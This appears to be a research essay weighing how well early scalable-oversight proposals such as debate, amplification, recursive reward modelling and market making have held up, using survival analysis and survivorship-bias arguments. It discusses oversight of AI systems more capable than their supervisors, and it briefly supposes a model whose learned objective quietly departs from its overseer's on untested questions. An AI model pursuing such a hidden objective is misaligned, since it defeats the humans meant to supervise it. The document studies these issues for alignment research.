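On people's work, the last level did better than a vote among seven separate answers, which takes about the same effort and was right 85.9% of the time. So the critiques added something besides extra labour. On the AI's work, nearly all the benefit came from seeing its answers, and the last level was slightly worse than the one before. Each test had only about 64 questions, so neither the rise from 90.6% to 93.8% (two questions) nor the fall from 70.3% to 65.6% (three questions) is good evidence about what deeper levels do.

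How an assistant presents its help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied people checking facts in 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people, but people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided those sentences by majority vote and the AI decided the rest. It rose to 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's search results and quotations.

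Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the quotations was no better than giving them no help. It made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Errors could pass from one agent to the next in this way in recursive reward modelling. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. An assistant that helps in one round of training may therefore need redesigning for the next.

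In some newer research, people help AI evaluate answers instead of AI helping people. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses people's critiques to help train an AI judge, which then rates answers by itself. This may produce better ratings, and the researchers report improvements on seven tests of AI judges. But the AI judge replaces the human evaluator that recursive reward modelling was meant to assist.

Under the cohort's rules, recursive reward modelling is partly supported. Colleagues of the people who proposed it built the critics, which helped people find errors, as the proposal predicted. The repeated loop, on which the safety argument depends, has not been convincingly tested. RLHF should not add to this credit, because it is the plan's starting point, it existed before the 2018 proposal, and the cohort already credits it to narrow reward modelling.

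### Feedback from a model that follows written rules

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without collecting any human ratings of harm. They began with a helpful model that would also comply with harmful requests. The model criticised its own answers according to a written principle, such as avoiding illegal advice, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, a model picked the better of two answers according to a principle, and its choices replaced people's choices in RLHF.

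People who compared the results preferred the assistant trained with this method to ones trained on human ratings of harm, partly because it explained its refusals instead of dodging the question. The method used only about ten principles, whereas RLHF usually needs tens of thousands of ratings.

There is little evidence that the old proposals led to the methods credited to them. Bai and colleagues thanked Christiano for discussions and cited amplification and debate in one sentence, as specific proposals for scaling up supervision. They did not cite the reward modelling proposal. A citation shows that researchers knew of an idea, but not that they used it. For instance, McAleese and colleagues cited market making, but CriticGPT lacks the model that market making uses to predict what a person will finally believe.

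Constitutional AI also differs in structure from debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. Those proposals use AI help to strengthen a person's judgment, whereas in Constitutional AI people write the principles and a model makes the judgments about harm. A defender could answer that amplification also allows stand-ins for the person. Hubinger noted that a real person need not answer every question, and Christiano and colleagues trained a model to predict how their human expert would split up a question. But that model learned from records of the expert splitting up questions, while the judge in Constitutional AI relies on its own reading of a principle.

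Bai and colleagues deserve most of the credit for Constitutional AI's success. They wrote that AI supervision could work for very capable systems if the supervisor's abilities keep pace and the supervisor stays aligned. The older proposals were attempts to explain how people could know that it had stayed aligned. Constitutional AI was tested on answers that ordinary people could compare for themselves, so its results don't show whether it can supervise work that people can't judge.

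### Reasoning models and Deep Cogito

Amplification is also called iterated distillation and amplification, where distillation means training the model to match the improved answers. If the improvement can come from any kind of help or extra time, and not only from a person, the cycle describes much of modern training.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, are the most prominent example. Training makes the successful chains more likely. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its model R1-Zero with automatic rewards for correct answers and for following a set format, without first using examples of good reasoning.

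Christiano and colleagues already explained why this is a different method in their 2018 paper on amplification. They compared their approach with Expert Iteration, in which a search procedure finds better moves in a game and a model learns to play them. AlphaZero works similarly. They considered the two methods very similar, except that Expert Iteration has an external measure of success, such as winning, and amplification does not. In amplification, the model learns what counts as a good answer from the way a person splits up questions and combines the results, so removing the person would also remove the goal.

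By this standard, training a model on mathematics problems with known answers is much closer to Expert Iteration than to amplification, because it involves no amplified person. Reasoning models also do their slow thinking when they answer a question, whereas amplification was supposed to train a model to give the answer without repeating the work. The use of reinforcement learning doesn't rule out amplification, since Christiano and colleagues expected that important applications would often learn a reward from the amplified person's judgments and then train a model to maximise it.

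Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company, has a better claim to using a method that came from one of the old proposals. When it released its first models in April 2025, it said it had trained them by iterated distillation and amplification. It described using extra computation to reach better answers, then training the improved ability into the model. It said that repeating this would make a model's intelligence depend more on computing power and less on the limits of its original overseer.

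The name and the cycle come from the older work. But in the original proposal, the overseer provides the goal, and each round is supposed to extend her judgment to harder questions. A cycle that makes a model less dependent on its overseer may make it more capable without making it more faithful to her intentions. Deep Cogito supported its claims with scores on capability tests, which can't show whether the safety argument for amplification holds. Neither its models nor reasoning models in general are a reason to change the label given earlier to imitative amplification.

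### Did the theory guide the engineering?

Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the theory had little to do with what the people who proposed it built. In *What just happened?* (2026), he writes that the merits of amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling "were immediately decoupled" from the engineering. Christiano, Irving, Leike and Dario Amodei worked instead on RLHF, first in toy environments and then with language models. Ngo sees very little in the RLHF papers that would distinguish them from the work of someone who only wanted to make AI more capable.

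Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, but the papers on language models added reinforcement learning because it performed better. This is a fair objection to crediting RLHF to the imitative version of amplification. It is a weaker objection to crediting recursive reward modelling, which was openly based on reinforcement learning, or Christiano's 2018 paper, which anticipated the change.

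If Ngo is right, it should be hard to find examples of the step that was supposed to follow RLHF, in which people would use AI help to train models on work they could not judge alone. The published evidence mostly bears this out. OpenAI announced that it was starting to use critics in training, but nobody has published a comparison showing that this produced a better model, and OpenAI's later account of code training emphasises automated checks. However, companies keep many details of training private, so the step may have gone further than outsiders can see. AI-assisted oversight also did reach production in the code reviewer, though in a different role.

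In a 2023 essay, Christiano defended the work on RLHF, arguing that it is hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems before basic solutions are working. On this view, the plan was to build RLHF first, as a foundation for debate and amplification. He also thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. He argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then have been more sudden.

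Ngo replies that OpenAI's own raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained by RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger, which by his account had learned from examples. He takes this as a sign that RLHF mattered a good deal to ChatGPT. The comparison shows that RLHF made a model more pleasant to use, but not how many fewer people would have used ChatGPT without it. If Christiano is right that RLHF made little difference to ChatGPT, then RLHF deserves less blame for speeding up AI, but it also deserves less credit for making ChatGPT work and so counts for less as a success.

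Readers disagreed with Ngo on other grounds. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected that Ngo seemed to want researchers to pass over simple approaches and to restrict which questions they asked. Ngo answered that he wanted no such restrictions and was complaining about engineers who asked only whether something would work in the short term. Another reader, replying to an earlier post in the series, suggested that making AI more capable may have been easier than aligning it. In that case, a poor ratio of safety to capability would not prove that anyone had chosen badly.

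The experiments are the strongest evidence against a complete break between theory and practice. Researchers spent years testing debate, summarising books with the help of earlier summaries, and training critics, and they often named the proposal they were following. Without those proposals, it is hard to explain why so many of them measured a human judge's accuracy and not just the model's.

Some of this work would probably have happened without the proposals. McAleese and colleagues cite neural networks from as early as 2018 that were built to review human-written code and had no connection to recursive reward modelling. Using one model to find another's mistakes is a fairly obvious next step. The proposals' more distinctive contribution was the question of whether a person with such help can supervise a system that is better than she is at the task.

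### Loose matching helps failures too

Counting later methods as successes for amplification because they resemble it would inflate its record. Constitutional AI, reasoning models and Deep Cogito's models would all count, although none of them tests whether an amplified person can keep a more capable model aligned.

The same leniency can make proposals that did badly look successful, because there are enough later methods that almost every proposal resembles one that worked. A defender of HCH could point to recursive language models, which call copies of themselves to read parts of a long text. A defender of market making could point to CriticGPT, because a critic that changes a rater's mind does roughly what Adv does. A defender of imitative generalization could point to any system that learns written instructions from data.

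Suppose a proposal has four distinctive parts, and each later method has a 10% chance of containing any given part by coincidence. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 later methods shares at least one part is more than 99.9%, while the probability that at least one shares all four is about 0.2%. If one shared part were enough to credit a proposal, a bad proposal would be credited almost as often as a good one, so the credit would be hardly any evidence of foresight.

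The over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found should not count as a refutation of recursive reward modelling, because they did not train a new model on their raters' judgments. McAleese and colleagues did not do this either, so their study can't count as a success for the full proposal.

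## Does going untested count against a proposal?

Nobody has trained the models that market making calls for, and nobody appears to have run imitative generalization at all. Anyone counting how many proposals in the cohort succeeded or failed has to decide how to treat untested ones like these. Medical statisticians routinely face the same decision, because patients move away, join a study late or stop coming to appointments before their outcomes are known.

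### Censoring

Statisticians call a case censored when observation stops before the outcome is known. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of cancer patients who are still free of relapse when a study closes. Their time to relapse is unknown, but it is longer than the time the researchers watched them. A patient who was well after four years therefore provides some information, though less than one who relapsed or completed the study.

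The table shows six invented oversight methods. A method counts as sound if it survives five years of attempts to break it.

| Method | Years under test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Broke |
| B | 2 | Funding ended, still unbroken |
| C | 3 | Broke |
| D | 4 | Researchers changed jobs, still unbroken |
| E | 5 | Survived |
| F | 5 | Survived |

If we drop B and D because their tests never finished, two of the remaining four methods survived, or 50%. If we count them as failures, two of six survived, or 33%. Both figures are too low. Counting B and D as failures is unfair because neither broke. Dropping them is also unfair, because either one would have stayed in the count if it had broken early. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes this second mistake with patients followed for less than five years, whom researchers would count if they died but not if they lived.

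The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each case for as long as someone was watching it. When A broke, six methods were under test and five survived. When C broke, four were under test, because B was no longer being tested, and three survived. The estimated chance of lasting five years is 5/6 × 3/4, or 62.5%.

A seventh method that nobody tested would add nothing to either fraction, like a patient who moved away on the day she joined a study. Leaving it out doesn't bias the estimate if it was as likely to survive as the others. But if researchers avoided it because it was obviously hopeless, the correct estimate for all seven methods is about 54%.

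So the calculation is reliable only if cases went missing for reasons unrelated to how they would have done. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives an example where this assumption fails. Patients whose drug isn't working may transfer to another hospital, and they are also the most likely to stop taking it, so the patients who remain make the drug look better than it is.

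When dropping out is itself a bad sign, it can make sense to count the missing as failures. In *Survival Analysis Part IV* (2003), Clark and colleagues mention a review of nicotine replacement trials that treated everyone who disappeared as still smoking. They also suggest analysing doubtful cases both ways. In the table, counting just B and D as failures instead of censoring them lowers the result from 62.5% to 33%.

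An analyst can't tell from the data which treatment is right. The statistician Terry Therneau was asked how to check the assumption, and he answered in *independent censoring* (2016) that no test for it exists. The analyst has to find out why each case went missing.

Knowing the reason can also let us correct the bias. Breheny's lecture notes, *Censoring mechanisms*, simulate a study in which patients who live longer tend to join earlier, which violates the assumption. The pattern arises because there are two kinds of patient, and an analysis that accounts for the kind removes the problem. Likewise, if doubts about a proposal explain why nobody tested it, a reader who has already marked it down for those doubts should not mark it down again for the missing test.

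### Why nobody ran the test

Of the reasons a proposal might go untested, the lack of a capable model counts least against it. That lack held back good and bad proposals alike, so it is hardly evidence about merit. But it stops being an explanation once capable models exist. Holmes built a small version of market making in 2024 with freely available models, so the lack of a language model can't be what has stopped people from training it since then.

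A proposal is harder to judge when it went untested because a tool is missing. Market making needs a way to confirm that neither model plans ahead, and imitative generalization needs a form of z that people can read and a computer can search. Either proposal might still work if someone invented what it lacks. But a plan that depends on an invention is worth less today than one that doesn't, and the invention may never come.

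A missing tool does not excuse every missing experiment. Hubinger thought ordinary fine-tuning could train both of market making's models. Researchers could then measure, without inspecting either model, whether M gets better at predicting people's opinions. The missing piece is more central to imitative generalization, but someone could still try Barnes's husky example with a one-paragraph z.

Some assumptions can't be settled by any finite experiment. A reader of *AI safety via market making* imagined a model that predicts what a person will think after a fixed number of rounds, more than any training question required. On the training questions, it would match a model that predicts her final opinion, and it would go wrong only on questions that take her more rounds to settle. Hubinger called this a failure of inner alignment. He guessed that a model whose objective really was to report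 her final opinion would not have a fixed cut-off, because that wouldn't be the simplest way to do it.

No experiment could check this for every question, because there is always one that takes longer to think through. Every method has to work on cases beyond its tests, so this doesn't count against market making in particular, but it does limit how much a success could show. Failure would be easier to detect, because the assumption would be in doubt if people regularly rejected M's answers after thinking for longer than anyone had in training.

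Authors also stop working on their proposals, and how much this counts against a proposal depends on why they stopped. Researchers abandon sound ideas for better ones, for new jobs or because funding runs out. Hubinger was the sole author of the market making proposal, so a change in his plans could have ended the work whatever its merits. Christiano gave reasons when he turned from learning the prior to eliciting latent knowledge. Those reasons are evidence about learning the prior, and the change of project itself adds little to them.

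Sometimes a newer scheme absorbs an older one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalised market making to other kinds of decision, and the work on eliciting latent knowledge took over the problem behind imitative generalization. This counts slightly in the older idea's favour, since someone thought part of it worth keeping, but it makes a test of the original less likely. *Notes on Learning the Prior* values Christiano's idea as an exercise, not as a complete plan that might or might not "work". It would be odd to hold a lack of experiments against an idea used this way.

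Doubts strong enough to make a test seem pointless are evidence about a proposal's merit. Suppose half of all proposals are sound, and such doubts stop researchers from testing 20% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. A proposal that went untested for this reason has a 25% chance of being sound. If lack of a model had instead stopped tests of 40% of both kinds, a proposal that went untested for that reason would still have a 50% chance of being sound.

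The missing training run is weak evidence against market making. For the first few years no model was capable enough, and after that the most likely explanation seems to be lack of interest. Doubts about the proposal may have contributed. But the critic talked about writing a short program to test his coin example, and the discussion contains no result from it. People don't usually skip such an easy test because they are sure of the answer, so the missing result also looks like lack of interest.

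Imitative generalization is in a worse position because its developers came to doubt central parts of it. But those doubts are already public and count against it directly, so the lack of a test is almost no further evidence against it.

### Debate and market making as a pair

If attention determines which proposals build up a record, two similar proposals that received different amounts of attention should have very different records. Debate and market making are nearly such a pair.

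Hubinger based market making on debate and aimed for nearly the same result. He admitted in the comments that he didn't believe very strongly that his version would do better. The people involved also overlapped. Hubinger thanked Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper, for talking through the ideas that became market making. The AI Alignment Forum lists *Learning the smooth prior*, which Hubinger wrote with Irving and Shah, under market making.

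There seem to be no published figures for the staff time spent on debate or market making, so the evidence for a difference is indirect. Beth Barnes worked on debate at OpenAI, and in 2021 she told Filan what she had learned from watching people debate. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran later studies. Debate has had more than a dozen experiments since 2018, while market making has had two, a course project in 2024 and another experiment in 2025. The nearest thing to a staff count from the period is Harth's (2020) statement, in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, that at least five people at Ought had worked on factored cognition for several years. No comparable team is known to have worked on market making.

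Obscurity doesn't explain the gap well. A 2022 recruitment post for DeepMind's alignment teams links to Hubinger's proposal, so at least some of the people working on debate had probably seen it.

If two methods are equally good, the one tested in more experiments is more likely to have at least one encouraging result. If every experiment had a 30% chance of an encouraging result regardless of the method tested, the chance of getting at least one would be over 99% with fifteen experiments and 51% with two.

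None of this proves that market making would have done as well as debate with the same effort. Researchers may have chosen debate because it was better. The critic of market making thought one could prove that debaters training against each other reach a stable outcome, because one side's gain is the other's loss. He expected no such proof for market making. Market making also requires developers to make two different models safe, whereas a single model can play both sides of a debate.

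Other differences have more to do with convenience. Debate had a two-year head start, and researchers can try it with two people and a judge. Testing market making's main claim requires a model that has already learned to predict people's final opinions. Comparing only two proposals isn't enough to separate the effects of these differences from those of merit.

People also find more flaws in proposals that get more attention. They discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments by running debates, and nobody has examined market making nearly as closely. If they had, its problem with coin flips might have turned out to be just as serious.

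### Tests that could only succeed

A proposal can also go without a real test while people are running experiments on it. In a comment on Harth's post, Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that Ought had tended to try things that would support a case for safety if they worked, rather than things whose failure would mean that factored cognition was wrong. He said this was why Ought talked about tasks as hard as the most difficult exercise in a textbook. Shah didn't expect a small group of people to solve such an exercise without extra tricks, and he didn't think Ought expected it either.

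Suppose a group would solve the exercise 10% of the time if factored cognition is right and 1% of the time if it is wrong, and someone starts out thinking the two equally likely. A success would raise her confidence in factored cognition from 50% to 91%, while a failure would lower it only to about 48%. Ten independent failures would lower it to 28%, but Ought's experiments were not independent, because they were all limited by having few people and little time. Ought's mixed results therefore could not have refuted the hypothesis, so the fact that they didn't counts little in its favor.

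There is a good defence of the strategy. Ought was small, and a success would have given others something to build on. A failure would have been hard to interpret, because the software, the instructions or the number of workers might have been at fault. A test designed to refute the idea might also have led people to reject it wrongly, because its supporters were counting on trees far larger than anyone could assemble from people. Inventors generally work this way, trying to get a flying machine off the ground, for example, and leaving others to argue that flight is impossible.

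The strategy is also fair in the long run, provided that people keep counting the failures. In the textbook example, the experiment succeeds only 5.5% of the time, and on average the small losses of confidence after failures exactly balance the large gains after rare successes. But if people dismiss each failure as uninformative and still count each success, their confidence can only rise. The cohort's labels are vulnerable to the same problem, because an experiment like this can move a proposal to "supported in part" but never to "failed".

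A fairer test would use a task that a small group should be able to do if the idea is right. Ought's experiment with film reviews came closer to this.

### When bad luck ends the record

Counting the proposals that people dropped corrects one bias but can introduce another. *Reverse Survivorship Bias* (Linnainmaa, 2010) shows how this happens with mutual funds. Investors measure a manager's skill by alpha, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to risk doesn't explain. A fund may close after poor returns because its manager is bad or because she was unlucky. If she was unlucky, the closed fund can't recover, and its record stays worse than her skill deserved. Lucky funds stay open, so their luck tends to average out.

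Linnainmaa used data on 2,599 US funds that started in 1984 or later. In his basic model, the average fund's true alpha was 0.05% a year, but the average calculated from each fund's own record was −0.71%. By another measure, funds that closed in their fifth year had an average alpha of −3.2%, compared with 0.07% for funds that survived it. He thought −3.2% probably understated the managers' skill. In the published version of *Reverse Survivorship Bias* (2013), he estimated that about 12% of funds had true alphas above 2% a year after costs.

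These figures come from a database that already includes dead funds. Leaving those funds out makes managers look too good, but including them all makes the average manager look too bad by roughly one percentage point a year.

Suppose 100 research proposals would each succeed in half of all experiments, and researchers drop any proposal whose first experiment fails. Fifty proposals end with a success rate of zero. The other fifty get a second experiment, after which 25 have a rate of 100% and 25 have a rate of 50%. The average observed rate is 37.5%, although every proposal's true rate is 50%.

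The bias affects some questions and not others. Linnainmaa points out that an investor who put equal amounts into every fund would have earned just what the records show. Similarly, a funder who wants to know what a set of research projects produced can take the record at face value. But someone judging whether a dropped idea was any good should assume it was closer to average than a short, bad record suggests. To do that, she needs to know how similar proposals did. The cohort gives only a rough idea of that average because it has just thirteen entries, and they share many of their parts.

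The correction for survivorship bias applies to proposals that people dropped after disappointing results, such as those Ought tested with human participants. It doesn't apply to market making or imitative generalization, because neither had early results that bad luck could have made disappointing.

### Closing the books in 2022

At the end of 2022, debate looked like a proposal to drop. The evidence was the game with handwritten digits, the discovery of obfuscated arguments, and that year's disappointing study by Parrish and colleagues. Under the cohort's rules, an observer would have recorded that debate had failed a test of a stated assumption and that researchers had otherwise tried it only in weakened form. Market making would have had a cleaner record because nobody had tested it.

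The better results for debate came in 2023 and 2024. If the researchers had given up before then, debate might now be regarded, like market making, as a clever idea from the years before capable models, with the added disadvantage of a published failure.

Debate's bad luck differed from that of Linnainmaa's unlucky funds. The 2022 result may have been accurate for short arguments written by people. Later studies used longer debates or stronger models, so the bad luck lay mostly in when and how researchers tested debate. An observer could have allowed for that at the time by asking whether the experiment met the conditions debate was supposed to need.

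Defenders of any failed proposal can say it was tested too early and cite debate, but debate is a biased example because it comes to mind only for having recovered. Nobody has counted the proposals that started equally poorly, received as much further work and never improved, so debate's recovery shows that an early verdict can be wrong but not how often. An observer in 2022 would have done best to record the test conditions along with the result: human debaters, one or two rounds, and no model trained to argue.

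## How much credit does a success earn once the other proposals are counted?

None of the thirteen proposals counts as supported in its original form. On the most convincing labels, three have partial support, six have been tested only in weakened form, and four are still unclassified. Debate is one of the three with partial support, although it also failed a test of an assumption its inventors had stated.

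Several of these labels were close decisions. In the table, a strict reader decides every close case against the proposal, and a lenient reader decides every one in its favour.

| Proposal | Entries | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1 | Supported in part, failed an assumption | Supported in part, failed an assumption |
| Recursive reward modelling | 1 | Supported in part | Supported in part |
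| Narrow reward modelling | 1 | Weakened form only | Supported in part |
| Imitative amplification | 2 | Weakened form only | Supported in part |
| Approval-based amplification | 1 | Weakened form only | Supported in part |
| Amplification combined with reinforcement learning | 2 | Weakened form only | Supported in part |
| Market making | 1 | Weakened form only | Weakened form only |
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools, microscope AI, STEM AI | 3 | Unclassified | Unclassified |
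| Imitative generalization | 1 | Unclassified | Unclassified |

The strict reader finds two partial successes and the lenient reader finds eight. The most convincing labels add only narrow reward modelling to the strict reader's two, for a total of three.

The five amplification entries that the lenient reader adds depend on two decisions: whether the 2018 experiment, which used programs in place of people, showed amplification working, and whether latent adversarial training showed relaxed adversarial training working. A yes to either question is enough to promote four of the five entries, so the lenient total comes more from the overlap in Hubinger's list than from separate successes.

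### Success rates with different denominators

The next table counts any proposal with at least partial support as a success. Its first row covers only amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate, the three that recent introductions to the field tend to name. This row counts amplification as one proposal.

| Proposals counted | Strict | Most convincing | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that introductions name | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
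| The nine with any kind of trial | 2 of 9 (22%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| All thirteen, unclassified ones as failures | 2 of 13 (15%) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| All thirteen, unclassified ones as successes | 6 of 13 (46%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

On the most convincing labels, early proposals look 13 to 44 percentage points better in the short list than in the whole cohort. Leaving out imitative generalization and market making, which Hubinger added later, changes the range little. It is 27% to 54.5% for the remaining eleven proposals and 23% to 54% for all thirteen.

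Even these bounds may be too narrow. A trial in weakened form doesn't settle whether a proposal works, so someone could reasonably treat those six entries as unknown too, which would raise the upper bound to 100%. A reader who counts only proposals supported in their original form would find no successes.

The cohort also has no clear failures. The only proposal that failed a test of a stated assumption is debate, which is also the best-known success. Most of the work missing from the short list is unfinished, so the usual account of survivorship bias, in which a few visible successes obscure many failures, doesn't quite fit.

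Outside research, a much larger share of failures can go unreported. *The Failure Gap* (2026) describes a study of 2.4 million news articles, along with social media and online reviews, that found failure under-reported in every domain. Glowing Amazon reviews of the painkiller Advil lowered people's estimates of its failure rate from 30% to 7%, when the actual rate was 52%.

### How much could be luck?

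An unsound method can produce an encouraging result, perhaps because the task suited it or the comparison was weak. If each of the thirteen proposals independently had a 10% chance of some success by luck alone, the probability of at least one lucky success would be 1 − 0.9<sup>13</sup>, or about 75%.

But the proposals share parts, and they can be roughly divided into five groups: amplification, looking inside models, learning a reward from feedback, argument in front of a person, and imitative generalization. If the proposals in each group succeed or fail together, the probability of at least one lucky success is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. That is lower than if every proposal were independent, but lucky successes would come in clusters.

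Nobody has measured the 10%, so the table varies it. The table also gives the chance of a record more like the actual one, in which the three partial successes count as two winning bets because narrow and recursive reward modelling both learn a reward from feedback. The division into five groups is debatable too, since Hubinger thought recursive reward modelling was effectively a form of amplification.

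| Chance of a lucky success | At least 1 of 13 | At least 1 of 5 | At least 3 of 13 | At least 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 75% | 41% | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | 95% | 67% | 50% | 26% |

Luck could easily explain one success, but it explains the whole record well only if lucky successes are common, which depends partly on how many results researchers have to choose from. Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy with a p-value of 0.044, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear 4.4% of the time if debate did nothing. In 40 independent experiments on a useless method, the chance of at least one p-value that low is about 83%. This is less of a problem for their experiments with people, because they ran only five.

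Selection also happens when results are summarized. Gho and colleagues reported that market making raised accuracy by up to 10%, which matches the average gain for the Qwen models on one of the five datasets. Across all 80 combinations of model and dataset, the average gain was 3.8 percentage points.

Repeated tests quickly make it unlikely that an unsound proposal will succeed by chance. If such a proposal has a 10% chance of passing one test, it has a 1% chance of passing two independent ones, and the probability that any of thirteen such proposals passes both is about 12%. With three tests, it is about 1%. This works only if the tests don't share a flaw. The two most encouraging early studies of debate both relied on a hidden text, so the second did little to rule out that debate was only passing on information.

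### What a passed test says about one method

Suppose 20% of proposals are sound, a sound one has a 60% chance of passing a test, and an unsound one has a 10% chance. Out of 100 proposals, 12 sound ones and 8 unsound ones pass on average, so a proposal that passes has a 60% chance of being sound.

These numbers are invented, and the last one matters most. If the test is easy enough for 30% of unsound proposals to pass, a proposal that passes has only a 33% chance of being sound. Similarly, Carro and colleagues point out that in debate experiments, unless researchers know what judges believed beforehand, they can't tell whether a high score afterward comes from the debate or from what the judges already knew.

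A sound method is six times as likely to pass the test as an unsound one, whatever happened to other proposals such as market making. Those proposals affect only the starting estimate that 20% of proposals are sound. The table shows how much that estimate matters as one method passes more independent tests.

| Share of proposals that are sound | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
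| 5% | 24% | 65% | 92% |
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| 40% | 80% | 96% | 99% |

Two people who start out 5% and 40% confident in a method disagree sharply after one test, but nearly agree after three. Direct evidence about a method eventually outweighs any evidence from other proposals.

Judging the practice of early theoretical work is different, because the share of sound proposals is what we are trying to estimate. Suppose someone thinks this share was either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. If one proposal passes its test, her confidence in the higher figure rises from 50% to 62.5%, and she gives that proposal a 60% chance of being sound.

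Now she learns that ten other proposals failed the same kind of test. Her confidence that the share was 30% drops to 32%, while her estimate for the successful proposal drops only to 50%. If that proposal passed again, her estimate for it would rise to 86%. The failures reduce the practice's credit by about half but reduce the method's credit comparatively little.

If the ten failures shared so many parts that they counted as only four, her confidence in the higher share would be about 50%, where she started. The actual cohort contains far fewer than ten failed tests, so it gives her little reason to lower her opinion of early theory. It also gives her little reason to raise it.

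### The forecasters who called the rare events

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, has worked on both halves of this problem: what happens when failures go unseen, and what we can infer from a spectacular success about the person behind it.

Denrell's paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that people form false beliefs about good management because they can observe only the companies that survived, and many others did not. Krakovsky (2004) describes how Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support for projects that most people doubted, but Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would require the same qualities.

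Survivorship bias is especially likely to make risky strategies look better than they are. Suppose 100 companies take a gamble with equal odds of earning or losing 20%, and the losers close. Another 100 play safe and break even. The surviving gamblers average a 20% gain and the cautious companies average zero, although the two strategies had the same expected return.

Working for years on a method that no model can yet run is a gamble of this kind, and so is continuing to work on debate after a disappointing result. Outcome bias adds to the problem because, as Denrell told Krakovsky, people call the same behaviour visionary when it succeeds and reckless when it fails.

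Knowing about the bias may not be enough to escape it. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed people successful companies whose founders had all graduated from college, or had all dropped out, and asked them to bet on a new company. The examples swayed the bets even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) examined individual forecasters using the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. The study covered about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, according to a *Boston Globe* article quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall.

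*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the forecaster with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record of all the forecasters. This forecaster missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also describes a forecaster who correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. The same man had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

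A simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this can happen. It generated 10,000 values of a quantity that averages zero and is only partly predictable. One forecaster uses all the available information, another always predicts zero, and a third, the extremist, adds 2.5 to the first forecaster's prediction for no reason.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of cases |
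|---|---|---|
| Uses all the information | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster but looks best to anyone who checks only the highest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found that this distortion disappears if people group cases by forecast instead of by outcome.

### Does this apply to the inventors of debate?

Denrell and Fang's 2010 study, which linked correct extreme forecasts to poor judgment, applies only in part to alignment proposals. It defines ability as average accuracy over many forecasts, and nobody has a record like that for alignment researchers. The economists in the study also couldn't change inflation, while people who believe in a research proposal can keep improving it until something works. Irving and colleagues presented debate as a possibility and listed ways it could fail, which is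 not an extreme forecast, so the study gives no reason to think they had poor judgment.

It is a reason not to rely on someone's next idea just because a previous one did well. Denrell goes further, saying that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". Three years of forecasts by about 50 people are thin evidence for so broad a claim, and his own explanation implies a limit. He contrasts sprinting, where a win is good evidence of skill, with trading, where much of the result is noise. Alignment experiments seem closer to trading. Debate had a poor result in 2022 and a good one in 2023, and the difference had nothing to do with its inventors' ability.

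### Can one success repay the failures?

Success rates don't measure how much each success is worth. If thirteen proposals cost one unit each and one of them returns 40, the funder is 27 units ahead despite twelve failures. An interviewer made a similar point to Denrell, saying that one hit in the stock market can lead to huge gains. He agreed, but said that people who then rely heavily on whoever had the hit probably won't come out ahead. A funder who pays for many proposals can accept both points, because she doesn't need to know in advance which proposal will succeed.

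Of the proposals in this cohort, narrow reward modelling has had the largest practical benefit so far, through RLHF. But RLHF had the least need to wait for capable models, so although its success is a good reason to fund a varied set of ideas, it gives little support for working years ahead of the technology.

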